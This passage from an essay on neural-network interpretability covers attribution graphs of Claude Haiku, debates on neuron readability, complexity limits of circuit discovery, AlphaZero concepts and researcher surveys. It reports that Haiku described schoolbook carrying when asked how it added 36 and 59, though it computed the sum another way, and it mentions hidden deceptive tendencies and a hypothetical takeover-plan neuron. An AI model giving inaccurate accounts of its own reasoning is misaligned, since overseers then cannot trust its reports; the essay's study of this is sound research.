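The researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's neurons using its own, much longer list of features (30 million for Haiku). Training reduces the squared difference between the original result and the imitation, plus a penalty for having many features active at once. After training, around a hundred features are active at each word or word fragment.

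To study one prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the imitation is wrong, so that the final output matches the model's exactly. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. As with h1 and h2, the contribution is the feature's activity multiplied by a weight. These contributions add up properly only if nothing between the features is nonlinear, so the researchers keep the attention pattern fixed as it was in the original run. They draw the result as an attribution graph, with features as points and contributions as lines, and remove the weakest parts. Finally, they label each feature after reading examples of text in which it is active, and group features with similar roles.

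Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example is an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

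The graph describes an imitation of Haiku, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. They fixed the groups and labels before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

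In the most convincing test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California. They had found the California features by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. Haiku then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Memorising the sentence about Dallas would not by itself explain this answer. Some swaps with places that are not American states also changed the answer, but the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly.

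Gyges could not explain the steps by which a chatbot had produced a line of verse that scanned. Lindsey and colleagues have partly explained how one model, Haiku, rhymes. They gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the last word. When they suppressed those two features and activated one for "green", a different last word became more likely, but only if they did this at the line break. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either Haiku had not planned or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

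A model's written reasoning is not a dependable record of the computation behind its answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One estimates the sum's rough size, and the other finds only its last digit, from 6 and 9. Suppose the estimate is between 88 and 97. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so the two paths together give 95. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

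Sometimes a model's text contains no explanation. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes an experiment in which researchers asked a later Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to count to five and "introspect deeply" at the same time. It returned only the five numbers. Finding out how the model had handled the instruction to introspect required looking at the activity in its layers, as the researchers were doing.

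### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published examples success cases and a biased sample, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The examples prove that Haiku has mechanisms for planning ahead and reasoning in two steps, but they don't show how often it uses them. Someone who chooses their own output to trace will probably not get a good explanation.

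Much of what is missing is lost when the transcoder replaces the model's neurons. Ameisen and colleagues tested this replacement without corrections on a small 18-layer model. The most likely next word stayed the same for 50% of a varied set of prompts, which excluded those on which the model was very confident. Adding corrections makes the outputs match every time, but nobody can interpret the corrections, so if they contribute a large part of an output, that part is unexplained.

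Two networks can also produce the same outputs by different methods. If one compares its inputs and the other counts them, someone who studied the first as a stand-in for the second would get the explanation wrong. Ameisen and colleagues looked for such differences by disturbing both their stand-in and the original model and comparing the effects. The two generally responded alike, with some deviations.

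Even a faithful graph is hard to read, because a short prompt can produce millions of connections. With the standard settings, researchers can remove about nine in ten of the features while losing only 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. But hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remain, and a person must group them into the handful of boxes in a published diagram. Lindsey and colleagues call these diagrams subjective simplifications.

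The graphs also show only what information moved from one word to another, not why the model moved it, because the researchers keep the attention pattern fixed. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the prompt supplies the N and the 18-layer model adds "DAG" to complete the acronym for an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but shows almost no effect from "National". The researchers suspect that "National" mainly influences where the model directs its attention, which the graph cannot show.

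Some of the tests are weaker than they look. When the researchers change a feature, they hold the activity in earlier layers at set values, so some of the effects they measure there agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

Better tools could reduce these losses, though some researchers doubt that the tools will ever recover everything. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who worked on both Anthropic papers, as saying that much of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

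### Whether the neurons were readable all along

The transcoder is necessary only if the model's own neurons are too mixed to use. Arora, Wu and colleagues questioned that assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of a sparse autoencoder, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through the neurons. This avoids relying on a transcoder's imitation of part of the model. However, even when a circuit involves few neurons, some of them may have no clear meaning.

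Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, went much further in an essay of 15 October 2026 called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped establish the view he now rejects by co-writing a 2020 paper that presented a neuron in InceptionV1 as a textbook case of mixed meanings, because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the essay, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes looking again at the familiar images, asking what single thing they might have in common, and seeing almost at once that it was a V shape.

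The new label, "V shape", predicts responses that "cats and cars" does not. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it ignores a dobermann's face and a snail's shell. But Head Topics adds that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape as an underlying feature. "V shape" may therefore be only part of a full description.

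Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixing comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and adds related ones. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters together. Another responded to "pr", to some strings of web code and to some text in Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found words with "pr" in both. Recursive generalisation is nearly the opposite of superposition, which would combine unrelated things because they rarely occur at the same time.

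In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. A pole appears to be one of the two directions, positive and negative, in which a neuron's activity can go. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% are still unexplained. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model with the 1.7% result.

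The sample is large enough for a rough estimate, since chance would usually move a figure of 70% by no more than four points. The definition of an explained neuron matters far more than the sample size. Under the old test, a neuron counted as explained only if a short text written by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variation in its activity. The new audit's criterion is whether a neuron has one main job, which is a matter of judgement. The 90% figure also comes from a different model and is a share of poles rather than neurons. As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not like-for-like measures of interpretability.

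Neel Nanda, first author on the modular addition study, now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. With enough imagination, people can find a common theme in almost any collection, such as counting in poetry and dice. A theme is useful only if it also predicts what else the neuron will respond to, as the V shape did.

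Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were right. Hindustan Times reports that he worries researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it is active together with a representation of socks. The nine-number network has a similar problem. Its hidden units keep their labels even when new output weights give the network a different rule, so the labels alone don't show how the units work together.

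Cammarata answers that understanding builds on itself. As in a crossword, each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours can mean, so a whole network might be easier to understand than one selected part. He suggests this could be most of what the field needs, but calls that idea "highly speculative". His whole essay is a working hypothesis, and IBTimes UK reports that a technical companion paper is still to come. Until other researchers can check how he judged the neurons, his individual examples are better evidence than his percentages.

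### The dead salmon

A readable label can be accurate and still reveal nothing about what a network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to predict social emotions. Brain scans measure activity at many points, and if researchers test them all without correcting for the number of tests, some will appear to respond by chance.

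The same can happen with features. If an irrelevant feature has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeming to fit a concept, a search through 30 million features will turn up about 300 false matches.

The paper's main evidence comes from networks with random weights, which have had no training and therefore have no skills to explain. Several of the field's standard methods still produce plausible explanations for these networks. The methods include sparse autoencoders, probes (simple models used to detect a concept in a network's activity), and even causal analyses, the family of methods that includes interventions.

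A single random unit shows how this is possible. Suppose a unit takes two inputs, x1 and x2, with randomly drawn weights of 0.7 and −0.9. Its value is ReLU(0.7·x1 − 0.9·x2), which is 0.7 for (1,0) and zero for the other three inputs. The label "first input on, second input off" describes it perfectly, and also fits one of the units in the network that compares its inputs. If the random unit has a weight of 1.2 into the output, setting the unit to zero lowers the output for (1,0) by 0.84 and changes nothing else, as the label predicts, so the label passes both tests even though the unit has no function.

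In a large network, the input text makes such accidents more likely. Words and topics already form patterns in the text, and random weights don't destroy all of them. A method that finds "features" in an untrained model may be finding those patterns.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state how uncertain it is and test it against explicit alternatives, instead of asking only whether it looks convincing. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts the effect of 80% of interventions on a trained model. That result is weak evidence about what the model learned if the same procedure scores between 70% and 85% on a hundred untrained copies, but much stronger evidence if it scores between 20% and 40% on them. The paper also recommends checking whether the data could single out one explanation, because several may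 fit equally well.

The account of modular addition holds up well by this standard. It identifies five frequencies out of 56, predicts that the network will fail without them and succeed without the rest, and provides a formula that does better when it replaces the network's scores. An untrained network cannot add, so it has no such success to explain. The switch from Austin to Sacramento is also good evidence, because the researchers predicted a specific answer that is correct for a different question. It is narrower evidence, since it concerns only one sentence, which they chose because the method had worked on it.

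A similar test could check Cammarata's 90% figure. Someone could mix neurons from Qwen3-32B with neurons from an untrained copy, hide which is which, and ask the same auditors how many have one main job. If they also found one main job for most of the untrained neurons, the figure would mainly measure the auditors' skill at finding themes.

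## Whether some networks can never be understood

Anthropic's researchers got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried to trace. Better tools may raise that share, but there are arguments that no tool will ever explain some networks. The shortest explanation might be too long for anyone to read, or it might take too long to find. Several explanations might fit equally well, so that nobody could call one of them right. An explanation might also use concepts that people don't have.

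### Networks with no short description

An explanation of a trained network is no help if it is as long as the list of weights. Lillicrap and Kording ask how far anyone could compress such a network, and compare two board games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows how many rules unbeatable play at Go would take. Lillicrap and Kording describe the rules for playing Go well as "heavy tailed", which means a player who knows the most useful few would still gain a lot from the rest. They estimate that there are about 10^1600 reasonably likely games of Go (800 moves with 100 choices each), so ruling out half of them achieves almost nothing.

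They argue that a network that plays Go well has to reflect the complexity of the game. A network that deals with the everyday world also has to hold many facts that follow from no principle. For example, they point out that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often carried by children and clowns, which nobody could work out from anything simpler. When they wrote in 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not read even the compressed versions.

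A counting argument proves part of this. If a network's weights fill a file of n bits, there are 2^n possible files, but fewer than 2^(n−10) descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter. Each description can stand for only one file, so fewer than one file in 1,024 can be shortened that much, and almost all possible networks are effectively incompressible.

But this proof covers every possible setting of the weights. Nearly all of those settings compute nothing useful, and training finds the exceptions. Wilson's guarantees about performance on new examples are informative only because real trained networks can be compressed fairly well.

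AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess, the training code and the starting value for the random numbers therefore give a very short but complete description of its weights, because anyone who repeated the run exactly would get the same weights. The same is true of a Go network trained this way, so Lillicrap and Kording's main example is, in the strict sense, highly compressible. Yet nobody could use this description to explain why the program moved its queen, because they would have to repeat the whole training run to get from the description to the move. A good explanation has to be both short and usable without an enormous calculation.

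A long description does not always prevent understanding either. Nobody can compress a telephone directory very far, but anyone can explain how they found a number in it. If a chatbot's knowledge of balloons works like that, an explanation of why it mentioned clowns would need only the few facts involved. Haiku's answer about the capital of Texas could be explained in a few steps, although the model as a whole surely has no short description. Go moves may be harder to explain, because one move can depend on many small considerations, as the verdict on a very long film review can.

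Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, lists Lillicrap and Kording among writers who deny that we can understand networks as algorithms. Lillicrap and Kording's own conclusion is more cautious. They accept that people may one day understand a network trained on ImageNet, and they suggest that researchers who think this is impossible look for a proof. They also mention the possibility that only a future superhuman intelligence could understand one.

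Lillicrap and Kording are more confident that the learning code is easier to understand than the network it produces. Papers on new networks give the architecture, the loss function and the learning rule in a few equations, and point to the data. Engineers who know these things can build a variant for another task, whereas the weights alone are useful only for the original one. Lillicrap and Kording also suggest that with a deeper understanding, programmers could write a strong Go network directly, in some intermediate language, without training it. Researchers have come close to this for addition modulo 113, where a formula with five cosines can replace the network's own scores, but nobody can do it for Go. Reading the learning code also gives only a modest kind of understanding, since theorists still can't fully predict what the code will produce.

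### Explanations that take too long to find

A short explanation is useful only if somebody can find it. Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied it to questions about single outputs. They considered models whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, and asked how hard it is to find the following:

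- The smallest change, meaning the fewest inputs that somebody would have to flip to change the output.
- The smallest sufficient reason, meaning the fewest inputs that settle the output whatever the others are.
- The count, meaning how many settings of the remaining inputs give the output 1 when some inputs are fixed.

If the rule is "at least one input is on" and the input is (1,0), then x1 being on is a sufficient reason for the answer, because changing x2 makes no difference. Under the nine-number network's rule, "exactly one input is on", neither input is a sufficient reason by itself, because flipping the other always changes the answer.

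Anyone can check every combination of two binary inputs, but 300 inputs have about 2 × 10^90 combinations. A single unit can be explained without this search. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when 5·x1 + 3·x2 − 2·x3 + x4 is at least 4, and the input is (1,1,0,1), which gives 9. The four inputs contribute 5, 3, 2 and 1 towards this answer; x3 counts for 2 because it would have subtracted 2 if it were 1. If only x1 is fixed, the sum could fall to 5 − 2 = 3, which is too low. If x1 and x2 are fixed, the sum is at least 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. So x1 and x2 are a smallest sufficient reason for the output, and we can find them by ranking the contributions and fixing the largest first. This method fails for a network with hidden units, because the importance of one input can depend on all the others.

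Barceló and colleagues proved the following:

| What to find | Decision tree | Single unit | Network with hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Count | Easy | Hard | Hard |

"Easy" means that an algorithm can solve the problem in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means that the problem is at least as difficult as a large family of problems, called NP-complete, for which nobody has found an easy algorithm. Most computer scientists believe none exists, but nobody has proved it. For the entry "harder still", even checking a proposed reason is hard.

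Networks with hidden units do worst overall, as people would expect. But decision trees and single units, which people often recommend as easy to interpret, each have a hard problem too. So a hard problem does not make a model opaque in the ordinary sense. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their notion of interpretability is definitive. They also showed, on a further unproved assumption, that finding the smallest change is harder for a class of networks with 36 layers than for the same class with 6 layers.

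Researchers who trace circuits look for important neurons rather than important inputs. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how much computation that search requires. Their basic problem is to find a small set of neurons, called a circuit, that gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is removed. This is hard even for one input, and harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. The problem remains hard when the network is shallow, and also when the circuit only has to be nearly the smallest, under any of the five standard kinds of approximation they considered.

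Some useful searches are easy, however. An algorithm can quickly find neurons that respond to one set of examples and not to another. It can also find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, a set of neurons that reproduces the output for a given input and contains at least one neuron whose removal changes that output.

A simple argument shows why this is easier. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and its output changes when all of them are removed. If researchers remove the neurons in a fixed order, then at some point removing one more must change the output. They can find such a point by testing the network with half of the neurons removed, narrowing the search to the half of the list where the change must happen, and repeating. This takes about ten tests, whereas checking every possible set of neurons would take about 10^301. However, the resulting circuit may include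 hundreds of neurons that contribute nothing.

Adolfi and colleagues think this explains some mixed results in the field. A well-known automatic method tries removing components one at a time and leaves out those whose removal hardly changes the output. The method is fast, so it probably can't solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They would therefore expect its circuits to contain unnecessary parts and sometimes to fail on untested inputs.

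### The worst case and the typical case

These results concern the worst case. If the usual assumptions are correct, no fast algorithm can solve the hard problems for every network, but an algorithm might still be fast for nearly all the networks people train.

The proofs use specially constructed networks. ReLU(1 − x) turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it acts as a logical "not", and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) acts as "and". Enough of these units can encode any logic puzzle as a network, including puzzles that nobody can solve quickly. A network trained to recognise cats may not contain any such puzzle.

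Computer scientists often solve large practical examples of NP-complete problems, even though they cannot solve the hardest ones. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the search for a circuit on one input into satisfiability, the best-studied of these problems, and solve it with existing programs. They also accept that trained networks may have a structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far is against this, because current methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that do not behave like the network. This evidence is indirect, since a method can also fail because it is poorly designed. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation, and would like to know what makes particular models hard to interpret in practice.

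Someone can also understand a network perfectly even when some questions about it are hard to answer. For example, somebody could build a network out of "not" and "and" units that multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1 and outputs 1 if the result is a particular 600-digit number. If that number is the product of two large primes, nobody has a practical way to find an input that makes the network output 1, yet the person who built it can explain the whole network in a sentence. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues explained a network that does addition modulo 113 by recognising the trigonometry it used, without ever finding its smallest circuit.

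### More than one explanation that fits

Even when researchers find an explanation, it may not be the only one. Suppose that training produced a network containing both of the small networks for the "exactly one" rule, the one that counts its inputs and the one that compares them:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h4 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 − 2·h2 + h3 + h4

The output is 2 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, and anything above one half counts as "yes". There are 16 ways to keep or remove the four hidden units. Six of them still give the right answer for all four inputs:

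| Units kept | Smallest possible? |
|---|---|
| h1, h2 | Yes |
| h3, h4 | Yes |
| h1, h2, h3 | No |
| h1, h2, h4 | No |
| h2, h3, h4 | No |
| h1, h2, h3, h4 | No |

Someone who searches for the smallest circuit may conclude that the network counts or that it compares, depending on where the search starts. Either way, they would have correctly identified units that are enough for the task. They would be wrong only if they claimed to have described the whole network.

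Researchers learn more from interventions, but interventions test something slightly different. If researchers remove h2 from the full network, the output for (1,1) becomes 2, which is wrong. Removing any other single unit changes no answer. So h2 seems essential, although h3 and h4 can do the whole task without it. Adolfi and colleagues therefore separate the problem of finding units that are enough by themselves from the problem of finding units whose removal changes the output.

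In the very small trained networks that several algorithms fitted equally well, a single algorithm could also fit perfectly in several different places inside the same network. This proves that the usual tests don't always single out one explanation, but it doesn't show how often that happens in large models. Large models have many more places where an algorithm could fit by accident, but they also handle many more inputs on which a wrong explanation could fail.

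Testing a network's outputs can't always show how it computes them. Morrison's example is a network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the number and then add two (2x + 2), or add one and then double the result (2(x + 1)). The usual way to decide is to look inside the network for a part that represents 2x or x + 1, but Morrison thinks networks may rarely have such parts.

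Instead, Morrison proposes defining a network's algorithm by how fast the network learns related tasks. A network that computes 2x + 2 needs one change to produce 4x + 2 and two to produce 4x + 4. A network that computes 2(x + 1) needs two changes to produce 4x + 2 and one to produce 4x + 4. Morrison trained two small networks on the original task, starting from different random weights, and then retrained each on six related tasks. One learned 4x + 4, 8x + 8 and 12x + 12 faster, and the other learned 4x + 2, 8x + 2 and 12x + 2 faster, so by this definition they had learned different algorithms.

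Morrison's short paper shows only these two networks, so the result is an illustration. The definition also makes a network's algorithm depend on its learning rule and training data, an odd consequence that Morrison accepts. Two networks with the same weights could then have different algorithms if their developers planned to retrain them differently. That is hard to reconcile with Søgaard's argument that identical networks must be equally opaque.

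Whether any of this limits understanding depends on what people want from an explanation. When two explanations disagree about some input or intervention, as counting and comparing do when both inputs are 0.5, researchers can test them on that case. If they agree about every possible test, as two ways of writing the same formula may, there is probably nothing left to discover. People who want only to predict or control a network can then use either.

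### Concepts that match none of ours

Even an explanation that is short, easy to find and the only one that fits might use categories that no person has. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects a version of this fairly soon. He thinks computers will produce solutions to physics problems that physicists can no longer understand, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises his view from an excerpt of a book by the reporter Grace Huckins. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable because physicists want to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

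Chess is a good test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts, because AlphaZero plays better than any human and did not learn from human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach some of AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters.

The researchers assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity. Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it rated best with some it rated lower, and looked for a direction along which the best one scored higher at every step. They then filtered the candidate concepts for teachability and novelty. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version improved on other such positions. A concept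 counted as new if it fit the activity from AlphaZero's own games better than the activity from human games. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2%.

The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, but without an explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

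| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

These percentages represent 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 after it. All four players improved, though one improved by only one puzzle. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, so part of the gain may have come from easier puzzles at the end.

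The players' comments show more clearly what they learned. One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In a puzzle illustrating it, the grandmaster chose White's natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakened the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better, a sacrifice that would have lost the game without the pawn move. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained in ordinary chess terms why the pawn's new position mattered. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

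Another concept involved giving up material for more space on the board. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in a later one. Schut and colleagues conclude that this player did not learn the concept and suggest that teaching it may require more examples.

In these cases AlphaZero mostly used ideas familiar to human players but prioritized them differently. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players rely on rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, and that AlphaZero never acquired them. The evidence that its concepts are new to people is indirect. In one layer, the network's activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for positions from AlphaZero's games, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games.

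The experiment is fairly good evidence that people can learn some of a superhuman network's concepts, but poor evidence about the rest, because the researchers chose concepts that another network could learn. Newsroom America adds that it is difficult to judge how completely the grandmasters understood the ideas, and that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Unlike a chess player, who only has to find the right move, a physicist also has to explain a result to colleagues.

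To prove that human understanding is limited in principle, somebody would have to show that no amount of teaching could give people a certain concept. A failed lesson isn't proof, because a better one might succeed.

### Whether every striking property has a reason

A more radical possibility is that a network does something remarkable for no reason at all. By contrast, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has proposed a "no-coincidence conjecture", which is roughly that a striking property of a network always has a reason that somebody can check.

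Suppose a network with 300 on-or-off inputs outputs 0 for all 2 × 10^90 possible input combinations. If its outputs were like coin tosses, this would be extremely unlikely, so people would look for a cause in the weights. The last unit might have a negative bias so large that no input could overcome it. Anyone could confirm this by adding up the largest possible contributions to that unit, without trying any of the combinations. According to the conjecture, such a reason always exists, even when it is much less obvious.

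The hardness results suggest that such a reason can't always be a full proof. Barceló and colleagues showed that checking a sufficient reason belongs to a class of problems where most computer scientists believe some true answers have no short proof. The reason would then have to be weaker, such as an argument that makes the property unsurprising.

If the conjecture is true, it rules out some kinds of mystery, but it doesn't guarantee that people will understand any particular network. The reason for a striking property might be very hard to find, or so long that only a computer could check it, like the proof of the four-colour theorem. The conjecture also covers only striking properties. A chatbot might write "clover" instead of "blossom" because thousands of small influences happen to add up slightly in favour of "clover". This isn't striking, and there may be no better explanation than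 the sum of those influences.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that complex systems are hard to explain from the bottom up, but that this doesn't make them mysterious. For example, the number of cars on the road may explain a traffic jam well, without describing what each driver did. Large patterns might similarly explain much of a network's behaviour without accounting for each neuron. But the number of cars doesn't explain why a particular car stopped where it did, and people who ask about a single output often want that kind of explanation.

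### Limits of principle and limits of cost

One way to separate the two kinds of limit is to imagine that researchers have unlimited computing power and time. The hardness results would not matter then, because researchers could find the smallest circuit by trying every set of neurons. These results therefore describe limits on computing power and time, which may be severe in practice.

Even with unlimited computing power, nobody could give a short and complete account of everything in a model that has absorbed millions of unrelated facts, because its contents can't be compressed. Human readers can't overcome this limit even in principle, so the full contents of such a model are essentially opaque to them in Humphreys' sense. This limit applies to a single output only if the output depends on a very large number of influences that nobody could summarise. Such outputs probably exist, but no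 one has measured how common they are. The failures of present tools can't settle this, because those tools lose part of the computation before anyone tries to read it.

More than one explanation would also still fit, but all of them would agree on every test. A computer with unlimited time could search for the best possible lesson on a foreign concept, but it is unknown whether people could always learn from it. The four grandmasters had only four examples of each concept.

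## Why experts ask for explanations of outputs

Some explanations of single outputs are too long to read or too hard to find, but this matters little unless someone needs them. Surveys of AI researchers support only part of what commentators often claim, which is that experts need these explanations and worry more about unexplained outputs than about gaps in the theory of training.

### What researchers worry about

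In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question was about typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028. It asked whether users would be able to "know the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". A system would meet this condition if it correctly explained its internal decision-making in a way that people can understand, whether or not the decision was right. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report these answers:

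| Chance that users will know the true reasons | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 26% |
| 10–40% | 35% |
| About even | 20% |
| 60–90% | 15% |
| Above 90% | 5% |

Each person saw only some of the survey's questions, and 912 people answered this one, according to the 2024 preprint. About six in ten thought users would probably not know the true reasons. But these answers are forecasts, and someone can expect a system to remain unexplained without minding much.

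The survey's respondents also rated how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Unexplained outputs were not among the eleven, so the survey can't show where they would have ranked.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the analysis covered 1,580 people, and the same two developments came first. About half the respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Portfolio's report gives no new figures for the question about true reasons.

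An open question is a better test of what people worry about, because they can name anything. In the summer of 2024 O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They received 3,718 answers and sorted them into categories:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
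| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| "Black box" | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The "black box" category, which included worries about explainability and transparency, contains about 140 answers, and some of those may not be about outputs. In the example that O'Donovan and colleagues print, the respondent complains that researchers lack a strong theoretical framework for what happens inside an AI, which sounds more like a demand for theory than for explanations of outputs. But a question about one main worry will miss some interest in explanations, because someone who answers "bias" may want explanations to help find it.

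On average, the researchers in this survey were also less concerned about explanations than the British public was when asked a similar question about explanations versus accuracy. Specialists don't seem to demand explanations more strongly than other people do.

Neither survey can be taken to represent the whole field. The response rate was only about 10% for the 2024 AI Impacts survey and 7.6% for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts sample because those companies now publish less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints that AI Impacts' funding and the framing of its questions favoured alarming answers. Those complaints matter more for the figures on extinction than for the question about true reasons.

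Researchers also appear to worry about the pace and control of AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The last two figures come from different surveys, so they don't establish a trend.

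Some prominent researchers do care most about understanding the inside of the trained network. The clearest example is Amodei's April 2025 essay on the urgency of interpretability. He wants tools that could examine a model for hidden problems, such as a tendency to deceive people, before a company relies on it. He also notes that banks can't use an opaque model for decisions that the law requires them to explain. His main reason for explaining a single output is to find out what else the model might do.

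When an interviewer on the American television programme *60 Minutes* objected in 2023 that people had designed these systems, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, replied that they had designed only the learning algorithm, which he compared to the principle of evolution. He said that nobody really understands how the resulting networks work. His answer covers both how a network develops from its data and how it produces its outputs.

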